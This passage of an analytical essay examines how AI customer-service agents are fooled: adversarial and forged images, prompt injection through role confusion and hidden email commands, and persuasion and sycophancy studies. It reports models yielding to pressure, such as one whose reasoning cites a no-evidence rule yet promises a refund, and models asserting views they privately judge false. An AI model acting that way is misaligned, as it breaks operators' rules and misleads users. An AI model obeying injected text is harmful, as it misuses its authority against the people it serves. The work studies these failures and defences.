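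Ignoring gaming can also make a model less accurate. In one experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a model that did not account for gaming was 81% accurate before applicants adapted and about 54% accurate afterwards. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. A model that correctly predicted how applicants would adapt recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

Some changes to a model's inputs are real improvements. Someone who learns how a lender scores people might pay off a debt, and so become a better borrower. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, separate such improvement from attempts to "deceive the algorithm", and study when a firm can choose a rule that makes improvement more attractive than deception. The parents in Hardt and colleagues' example fall somewhere in between, since they break no rule and the books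 are real. In all these cases, the desires that matter are the applicants', because a model needs only a threshold to be gamed.

### The altered photograph

A customer with an intact item can alter a photograph of it to show fake damage, which might deceive a person as well as a model. The customer can also make changes that people can't see but that cause a model to register damage.

Forgery is the more practical method at present because image generators have made it easy. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a case from Hunan province in which a man used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds, and resold the good fruit. He did this on more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan, and a court convicted him of fraud. The article also describes a clothes seller who noticed that the cuts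 in a buyer's photograph of a garment were suspiciously neat and that the garment's bow was missing. The buyer backed down but applied again the next day, and the sales platform paid despite the seller's objection. It is unclear whether people or software approved these refunds.

In strategic classification terms, a forged photograph gets the customer a refund at almost no cost. Making forgery harder works better than demanding more dramatic evidence of damage, which, like raising the threshold, would hurt honest customers with small defects. In the loan example, if each fake point cost 0.5 instead of 0.1, only people above 68 could profitably reach a threshold of 70, and no qualified applicant would have to pay anything. The video call that staff at Boll & Branch requested has a similar effect, because it is a minor nuisance to someone with a torn sheet but a serious obstacle to someone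 without one. A law professor whom 肖 interviewed recommends closer human review only for large orders, new accounts and customers who often claim refunds, which would spare most honest buyers the trouble.

Invisible changes could affect the refund assistant too, even though it is a language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that needs only the vision encoder, the part of such a model that converts pictures into numbers. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes a family of methods that make one picture resemble another to several encoders at once, in the hope that the result will also work on models whose weights are secret. An intact blouse could in principle register as a torn one. (A picture can also carry written words that a model obeys as an order, but that trick works through language.)

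Commercial models are harder to fool. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.4, and found that pictures prepared on other models worked less well when used directly. It combined several techniques to strengthen the attack. For a customer who wants a refund on a blouse, faking a visible tear in the photograph is much simpler. The two methods also call for different checks. A clerk who glances at an invisibly altered photograph will see at once that the blouse looks intact, but may well accept a good forgery.

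### Malfunction or trickery

It is fair to say that an image classifier that takes a dog for a cat has malfunctioned, rather than been tricked, when the error comes from what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls an adversarial bug. An attacker who exploits a quirk of one set of weights is much like someone who holds a match under a thermostat.

It is less convincing where Ilyas and colleagues' explanation applies. There the model has learned to rely on a pattern that really does go with the label in ordinary pictures. The attacker puts the pattern where it doesn't belong, much as a criminal might plant false evidence for a detective. People's eyes have similar weaknesses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that some adversarial pictures seem to fool people who have only a short time to look, though it calls the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large".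 Unlike a detective, however, an image classifier only turns a pattern into a label and can't compare the pattern with other evidence. It is doubtful that a classifier has even a functional belief about the dog.

KataGo is a better candidate for deception. Its estimate that it was winning concerned the state of the game and guided its choice of moves, and the estimate fell sharply when its search finally reached the capture. That is much of what a functional belief requires. The adversary program may have intended nothing, but Pelrine deliberately played so that KataGo would misjudge the position. When a human player falls for a trap, people may say that the player miscalculated, but they don't usually conclude that there was no trap. The same reasoning applies to KataGo and to the chess program that takes a baited knight.

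## How text from a user or web page passes for an order

The refund assistant reads text, which a fraud filter does not, and the shop wants it to follow the instructions in some of that text. A dishonest customer can therefore try to get a refund without altering a photograph, by getting the assistant to read text that seems to come from someone with more authority, such as a manager.

### One text with several ranks

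Special markers divide the single sequence that a language model receives into *roles*, and developers train the model to give each role a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe five roles. In the refund assistant they would look like this:

| Role | What it contains | How the model should treat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The shop's rules | As the highest authority |
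| User | The customer's messages | As requests to meet within the rules |
| Tool | Order records, case notes, web pages | As information, never as orders |
| Reasoning | The model's own working before it answers | As its own conclusions, to act on |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | As its own words, to continue from |

The shop's software places the markers, and the customer chooses only some of the words between them. Prompt injection succeeds when the model follows those words as if they came from a higher role.

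A third party can also attack an agent by leaving text where the agent will read it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for a month of internal messages. An agent summarising the inbox might forward them, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers used only an email invitation to locate someone, extract data and turn on a boiler.

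Most workplaces also have more ranks than the five roles can represent. If managers and customers write to the assistant through the same chat window, both have the user role, so the model can't tell them apart by the markers.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for it to write debugging notes in. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in the compiler's home directory.

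The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler went wrong because it had authority from both the company and the customer and no way to keep the two separate. It had no desires, and it wasn't deceived in the usual sense, because the customer told it nothing false and it had no belief about whose permission it was using.

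His remedy is a *capability*, a kind of key that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one key for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging notes. A customer with no key to the billing file couldn't get the compiler to write to it, because knowing the file's name would no longer be enough.

The refund assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's authority to pay, and it takes requests from people who have no such authority. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre applied Hardy's idea to language models in a blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post, by David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites. In that attack, someone types database commands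 into a form field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this with queries that fix in advance which part is data, so the database never runs that part as a command.

David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they process every token the same way, to predict the next one. A job applicant could hide text in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, and the model might comply. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

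No hard boundary separates orders from other text, but the markers that label the source of each piece of text do affect what happens inside a model. The question is how much they matter when the words between them suggest a different source.

### How models tell who is speaking

Ye and colleagues measured this with probes. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for each of the five roles. They then trained a probe to predict the role from the model's activations. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only what the markers do to the activations. For each token it gives five probabilities that add up to 1, such as

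P(reasoning | *h*),

where *h* is the list of activations at that token.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for "reasoning", and the user's words scored 3%. With no markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside the user's markers, as though the user had typed all of it. The passages that sounded like reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" and 2% for "user".

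That result came from one conversation on one model. A broader test used four models and 200 real conversations, with the users' messages relabelled as tool output. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% for "user", depending on the model, and no model's average for "tool" reached 20%.

The way models behave under attack is evidence against a less alarming reading of these scores, that the probe detects only that a passage is reasoning and not that the model takes it for its own. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests, and the models complied with no more than 4% of them. OpenAI's own figures for standard methods of getting round the rules were just as low. When the user's message also contained text in the style of the model's reasoning, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all GPT-5 models, complied 17% to 52% of the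 time.

The quality of the reasoning hardly mattered. Sensible-sounding justifications worked 63% of the time, and absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time. But when Ye and colleagues kept the argument and removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probe's average score for "reasoning" also fell, from 79% for the imitations to 29% for the reworded versions. The models' real reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the imitations. A con artist who impersonates a clerk's manager has no such way to imitate the clerk's own thoughts.

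Ye and colleagues also tested the more common attack, in which a web page contains a command that appears to come from the user. An agent had to summarise a page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it to change how much the command seemed like something the user had written. They then sorted 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command itself registered as the user's. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

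This second result is a correlation, so some ways of presenting a command may make a model more obedient for other reasons and also raise the probe's score, without the score reflecting the cause of the obedience. Ye and colleagues partly rule this out, because the score still predicted success among presentations that all attributed the command to the user. The experiment on style is better evidence of a cause, though rewriting a text to remove its style may also remove something else that made it effective.

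For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less it registered as part of the operator's rules, and adding real system markers later in the input made no difference. This may help explain why, in the simulated retailer in *TACT-Bench*, sending two models the whole policy again just before the attack did not reduce their failures. The repeated policy may have come too late to register as rules.

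### A false order and a false approval

These models were *deceived* in the sense that they acted as if the forged text were their own reasoning, which is a false functional belief about who wrote it. The arguments in the text can't have persuaded them, since absurd ones worked almost as well as sensible ones.

People also judge speakers by how they sound, so a clerk may obey a caller who talks like a manager. But most clerks would hesitate if the phone displayed a customer's number. The models had the correct marker in their input throughout, and it barely affected how they represented the text. Because they relied on one cue and largely ignored better evidence, they were a little more like the thermostat than the clerk is.

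The forged manager's approval in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* worked differently. It was in the shop's own records, where a real approval might well be. Even if the assistant had recognised that the notes were tool output, to be treated as information and never obeyed, it would still have read that a manager had approved $325. Better recognition of roles would stop a note that *orders* the assistant to pay, but not one that falsely reports an approval.

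A model can improve on one of these weaknesses without improving on the other. Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model on a large benchmark of known injections. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet the same system card reports that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 does. A customer's statement that a manager has agreed is one such claim.

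### How often injection works now

Current models resist most known attacks, which is the obvious objection to Ye and colleagues' account. The security firm Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 known injections from public competitions. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The best model from any other developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others reached between 24% and 53%.

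OpenAI similarly describes its GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

A model can resist an injection because it recognises where the text came from, or because it has learned that such requests are usually attacks. Recognising the source can stop even an unfamiliar kind of attack, which learning the usual requests can't do. Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly resist in the second way, so low success rates for known attacks are weak evidence of how well they will resist new ones.

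Anthropic's results give this argument some support. Its tests include attacks by programs that Gray Swan has trained to find weaknesses in Claude models:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | With added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, trained attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
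| Coding, earlier trained attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, newer trained attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The safeguards are scanners that check what tools return before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Even with the scanners on, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

But the 56.87% figure is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. When a request looks like hacking, a separate filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks in that test came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks worked. This is the best evidence here against the view that models only memorise attacks, but it isn't conclusive. The filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and Gray Swan trains its attackers against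 earlier Claude models, so the one in this test may not have targeted Fable 5.1's own weaknesses. Ye and colleagues used their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, none of them a Claude model. These two sets of results therefore don't show whether Fable 5.1 tracks sources better or has just learned to recognise more disguises.

Anthropic considers the trained attackers an unusually harsh test, because they practise on the very scenarios in which they are tested and get 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know so much about their target, and repeated failures may give them away. On the other hand, an attacker who uses email can try a great many targets at once. Five of the 7,124 runs on the benchmark of known attacks ended in success, or about 0.07%. If the same rate applied to a thousand inboxes, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success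 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000 ≈ 50%.

Memorising attacks also makes a model less useful to honest users. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat genuine requests the same way.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Even if an operator can't stop a model from mistaking who is speaking, they can limit the damage. David C recommends using ordinary software to constrain what the system can do. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He also repeats a rule from a social media discussion that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it is processing that party's text.

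Applied strictly, the rule would make the refund assistant useless. Customers can't issue themselves refunds, so an assistant that had read a customer's message couldn't issue one either. According to the news site The Record, the rule's proponent acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A milder version would put the limit in the payment software. If that software refused to issue more than $100 without an approval in a system that only managers can write to, a forged approval in the case notes wouldn't release a larger refund.

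Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a more flexible defence, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team's messages.

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: read the messages, find Bob's address, send the reminder.
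2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these records against the operator's rules and allows or blocks the action.

A command hidden in the messages reaches only the second model, which can't send anything or change the plan. At most, the command can make that model return the wrong address. The operator can forbid sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources, but that would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same messages.

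CaMeL's checks happen only when the program is about to use a tool, so a plan can run for a long time before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before anything runs. For the shop, a suitable condition would be

Always(refund above the limit ⇒ a manager has approved it).

If some path through the plan breaks the condition, the planning model gets a description of that path and can try again.

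CaMeL protected agents well in *CapLite* (2026), letting through 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Three looser defences completed more of the tasks under attack but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL took 82 seconds on tasks that an undefended agent finished in about six.

In *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack but scored zero for useful work done under attack, while the undefended agent scored about 35. All three of these works propose rival defences, which creates an incentive to show CaMeL at a disadvantage. But one difficulty does come from CaMeL's design. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it has trouble with tasks where the next step depends on them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the model also needs a full description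 of what each tool will return, but treats writing these descriptions as a modest job that an operator does once.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, because it is designed to protect an honest user from third parties, but the shop that runs the refund assistant needs protection from the user. The shop would have to supply the trusted request itself, with a fixed plan such as "look up the order, find out what the customer says is wrong, compare the sum with the limit, then pay or ask a manager", and treat everything the customer writes as untrusted data. A message posing as a manager's order could then change only the values that the second model extracts from it. However, one of those values is the customer's account of what is wrong with the goods, and CaMeL can record that the account came from the customer but not whether it is true.

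## How social pressure works on language models

A customer can press a shop's AI assistant for a refund without impersonating a manager or saying anything false. She can admit that the shop's rules forbid the refund, then tell the assistant how upset she is, praise its kindness or remind it that it has helped her before. Labelling her messages as coming from a customer gives little protection, because the assistant is supposed to respond to customers.

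### Seven principles of persuasion

In May 2026, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published an experiment on persuasion tactics in PNAS. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The researchers asked for help with making regulated drugs and chemicals, which the models should refuse. The tactics came from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, who groups the ways people persuade one another under seven principles. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all.

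Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones:

| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A famous expert, not a stranger, made the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model had already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model that had taken more effort | 24% | 31% |
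| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | A remark that other people often look into this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative, not a stranger, made the request | 23% | 45% |

All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The figures don't mean that these models give out dangerous instructions half the time. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, since a tactic can't raise a rate that is already 100%. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the rates also include partial answers, which leave out details such as quantities.

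*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary version of the study, found a larger effect in 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, and persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When they added more insults and drugs, the increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Newer models are probably harder to persuade, but the size of the effect evidently also depends on which requests are tested.

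Wording also affects compliance. In the main study, compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a slightly wider gap than any of the principles produced. In the preliminary study, GPT-4o mini complied with one drug request 0.7% of the time under one control prompt and 99.9% of the time under another.

In the main study, the control prompt for commitment was just the question, with no story around it, and it got the forbidden answer 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all did worse. Asking plainly worked better than flattering the model, perhaps because the stories around the other requests looked suspicious. The comparison within each pair is still informative. For example, it shows that the model complies more when the story features a relative instead of a stranger, but not that appeals to family work in general.

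Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five other models, supports the warning. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure when the user pressed the model once, but social pressure worked better when the user kept pressing.

### An explanation without a wish to be liked

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they suggest two causes. In human writing, people defer to experts, return favours and keep to their commitments, so a model that learns to predict this writing learns that agreement tends to follow these cues. Developers then use human feedback to reward polite and cooperative answers, which strengthens the model's tendency to agree. On this account, a model can give in to praise without any wish to be liked, because praise makes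 an agreeable reply more probable.

This account fits well with what Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan: a model is more likely to do something if the user mentions a survey of people who said it should, but a survey of AIs has no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following the crowd, but hardly any of people following a crowd of AIs.

Models also sometimes noticed a tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls sharply when a model notices a tactic. People in books see through flattery too, so the account can also explain this result. But because it can explain both giving in and refusing, it is hard to test with experiments of this kind.

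Commitment produced about a third of the total increase, but its result is the hardest to interpret. Psychologists attribute the effect in people to a wish to act consistently. In the experiment, however, the control conversation contained one question, while the persuasive one also contained an earlier question and the model's full answer to it. The model may simply have continued the pattern of answering such questions. The earlier exchange may also have made the second request look more like ordinary study.

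Earlier text can strongly influence a model's moral judgements, even when the model did not choose that text. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models short accounts of people's actions to judge as wrong or acceptable. They then replaced a model's verdict with one it seldom gave and asked again without pressure. The models returned to their usual verdict about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted one. They returned to it even less often when the planted verdict came with a written justification. This doesn't rule out something like a drive for consistency, since a model may treat planted text as its own.

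### Which stage of training teaches a model to give way

If feedback training teaches models to give way, they should do so less before that training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of small open models from five lineages, from base models to finished ones. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly each model held its answer against a particular wrong one:

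gap = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer).

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap between them, measured as the log of their ratio, is log 8, or about 2.1. A suggestion reduces the gap by an amount that Yao and colleagues call the *push*. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that rarely switches may be hard to influence, or it may just have started with a large gap.

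Base models already responded to suggestions included with the question, and a professor's opinion influenced them more than the opinion of a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training increased some of these differences but rarely reversed them. This supports the first half of Meincke and colleagues' account, that models learn social cues from human text.

Objecting after the model had answered had a different effect. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, base models mostly kept it, but every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. Even on the 20% of questions they were most confident about, the final versions gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

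That result seems to support the second half of the account, but the effect of each training stage fits it poorly. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most after they had learned only from example answers. Preference training, which is supposed to reward agreeableness, then reduced the tendency.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, partly disagree with Yao and colleagues. They examined 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 lineages and found that models usually give way to pressure even before post-training begins. Post-training could then strengthen or weaken this tendency. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they wrote the model's first answer themselves and mostly used moral judgements instead of factual questions.

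One of their cases suggests how the two results might fit together. While OLMo 3 7B was still a base model, its developers began including instructions and answers in its training data. Before that change, a user's contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon its verdict than a neutral remark did. Soon after the change, the difference was 59 points. Perhaps models learn to give way from examples of conversation, whether they are trained on them before or during post-training. The Apertus models fit this explanation less well, because they rarely gave way until post-training, although their earlier training data included some instruction-style text.

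### Why a refusal can give way

Developers train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and these two goals can conflict in a single message. In 2023 Alexander Wei and his colleagues called this problem "competing objectives". A persuasive cue can work by strengthening the tendency to help until it outweighs the tendency to refuse, even if the model would still classify the request as harmful.

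The effect of persuasion depends on how firmly the model refuses in the first place. The rise in compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% is an increase of about 0.66 in log-odds. For a request that models refuse 99% of the time, the same increase would raise compliance only from 1% to about 1.9%. This calculation assumes that persuasion shifts the log-odds equally for both requests, which is at best roughly true, but it suggests why persuasion looks so powerful on borderline requests.

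Since 2023, training seems to have made refusals firmer in the areas it covers. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, compared two kinds of question. Some rested on a false factual assumption and others on a stereotype about a group of people. A second model played a user who held the mistaken view and kept arguing for it. Tang and colleagues counted a "collapse" when the tested model asserted the user's view as a general truth:

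| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to defend facts against a persistent user. That is plausible, but the two columns aren't strictly comparable. For stereotypes, conceding a point about an individual or giving advice to act on the stereotype didn't count as a collapse unless the model also endorsed the stereotype as a general claim.

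A developer can't just remove a model's tendency to give way under challenge, because the same tendency lets it correct itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tried to remove it from a small model, Qwen3-4B, by changing its activations. When answering without written reasoning, the unmodified model abandoned 6.1% of its correct answers when challenged and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. After the change, it abandoned none of its correct answers but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

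### Giving way on facts

The collapse rates in Tang and colleagues' experiment could not fall over time, because each conversation ended at the first collapse, before the model could recover. This is the right way to count for anyone trying to get a refund, since one success is enough. Small chances add up over repeated attempts, so someone who makes 24 challenges, each with an independent 0.9% chance of success, has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once.

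Persistent users are more effective when they adapt than when they follow a script. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50% of the false assumptions within five turns when the simulated user adapted its arguments, and on 20% when the user worked through fixed ones. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. Emotion may not have caused this difference, because the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

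Where reasoning was available, Tang and colleagues found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases when a model gave in, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the model "chooses to please a user". The cases are good evidence that the model hadn't lost the right answer, but weaker evidence that it made a choice, because a trained habit of agreeing could have the same effect.

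Models also differ in which kind of social pressure affects them more. Huang and Zhang measured how often models changed their verdicts when a user stated the opposite opinion and when a user only questioned the answer, then subtracted how often each model did so with no pushback. Stating the opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate by 38 percentage points, while mild questioning raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure barely predicted susceptibility to the other. Both had little effect on Claude Opus 5, so language models do not inevitably give way to pressure.

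A model that changes its answer when challenged isn't always giving in to pressure. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

Lee has a simple formula for whether challenges help overall. If a model is right at first with probability *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers when challenged, and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

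(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

When Lee allowed Qwen3-4B up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it initially answered 66% of questions correctly, then corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer answers and its accuracy fell slightly. *Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit in conversational question answering, where empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones but did not fix wrong answers.

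The formula gives a worse result for the refund assistant. Suppose it decides 95% of claims correctly and responds to challenges at the same rates as Qwen3-4B. If every customer challenged its decision, its accuracy would fall by almost 11 percentage points, because most of the decisions it reconsidered would already be correct. A dishonest customer challenges only correct refusals, so reconsidering those claims never corrects a mistake.

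### The plea and the ladder of small requests

In a conversation from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer gets a model to promise a refund by insisting on it, without offering any reason. The customer refuses to send photographs. The model's reasoning includes the rule that it can't authorise compensation without evidence, but its reply promises to go ahead with the refund. After one more impatient message, it replies that it will start the process immediately. The log records only chat at this point, so perhaps no money moved, but the shop would still have promised the customer a refund in writing. Another model in the same work kept to the rule and was criticised for repeating itself and losing empathy.

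An example in *EIBench* (2026) suggests that developers can train a model to respond warmly to pressure without also training it to give in. A simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop allows refunds only within 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model keeps repeating the policy, and the customer gets angrier. A version with further training acknowledges the customer's feelings, asks what is really wrong and offers a solution within the policy, which the customer accepts. This is a single example with a simulated customer, though, and a determined cheat might accept only money.

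*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models in ten kinds of customer service and found that airline support was the easiest to exploit.

A manipulator can try to use an assistant's agreement to small requests to win its agreement to a larger one. Suppose a customer gets a legitimate refund for a coat's missing button, then a small credit for the inconvenience, and then asks for a refund of the coat's full price. By the third request, the assistant's input contains two earlier agreements. The commitment result suggests that these make another agreement more likely, even if the assistant has no desire to be consistent.

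An agent with a memory could carry the effect from one customer to the next. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists the risk that an agent will treat past small refunds as a general rule for saving money, even where this encourages abuse. A shop could have its assistant judge each large claim in a fresh conversation that contains the rules and the evidence but not the earlier chat. Earlier, smaller requests would then not influence the decision, though the assistant might also lose facts that an honest customer had already explained.

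### Pressure on something that may feel nothing

According to the pressure account of manipulation, the target gives in because refusing would make it worse off. It isn't obvious how refusing could make a model that feels nothing worse off. When a user threatens to leave bad reviews, refusing may interfere with a goal the model was assigned, such as keeping customers satisfied, but refusing a plea about a spoiled birthday often doesn't interfere with any assigned goal.

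Feedback training made the model less likely to give replies that people disliked. If those replies included blunt refusals to upset users, training penalized such refusals. When a customer pleads with the finished assistant, nothing further happens to it if it refuses, but it may still give in because the earlier penalties shaped its behavior. Similarly, a person brought up never to contradict guests may agree with one whose opinion no longer matters.

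"Pressure" can also be defined without reference to feeling. A message puts pressure on the assistant if it makes a concession more likely without giving any reason why the concession would be right. A professor's opinion on a factual question isn't purely pressure, because it is some evidence about the answer. The customer's tenth repetition of the same demand is pressure, because it adds nothing to the case for a refund. The effect may work through an internal state, such as the "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the definition doesn't require one.

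This is a weaker notion than the one philosophers usually have in mind, and the experiments don't justify inferring the stronger one. If the models wanted to be liked, one might expect praise to be among the best ways to influence them, but liking produced one of the smallest increases in the PNAS study. That is only slight evidence, because the wording mattered so much. A better test would look at unprompted behaviour. A model that wanted approval might seek compliments or steer a conversation towards people who praise it, whereas a model that had only learned how conversations go would probably do so only if the conversation was already heading that way.

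## How false stories work on agents that cannot see the world

Unlike a plea, a false story would justify a refund if it were true. When a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, an assistant that refunds the customer is responding to the right kind of reason. The refund is a mistake only because the parcel did arrive, and nothing in the assistant's input shows that it did.

### Why faultless reasoning is not enough

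Suppose that 95% of the people who report a missing parcel are telling the truth, and that liars write exactly the same messages as honest customers. Before the assistant reads anything, the odds that a claim is genuine are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(story | genuine) / P(story | false).

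The fraction compares how likely an honest customer and a liar are to tell this story. If both are equally likely to tell it, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. In that case, even a perfect reasoner could not learn anything from the message about whether the customer is lying.

Whether to pay then depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Paying a liar loses the shop the price of the goods, say $40. Refusing an honest customer loses some future business, worth *c*. Paying is the better policy when

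0.95 × *c* > 0.05 × $40, or *c* > about $2.11.

Almost any shop would pay claims at those odds. But the false claims look just like the genuine ones, so an assistant that does the same will pay every liar. Each time, it acts as if a false claim were true (a functional belief) without having made an error in reasoning.

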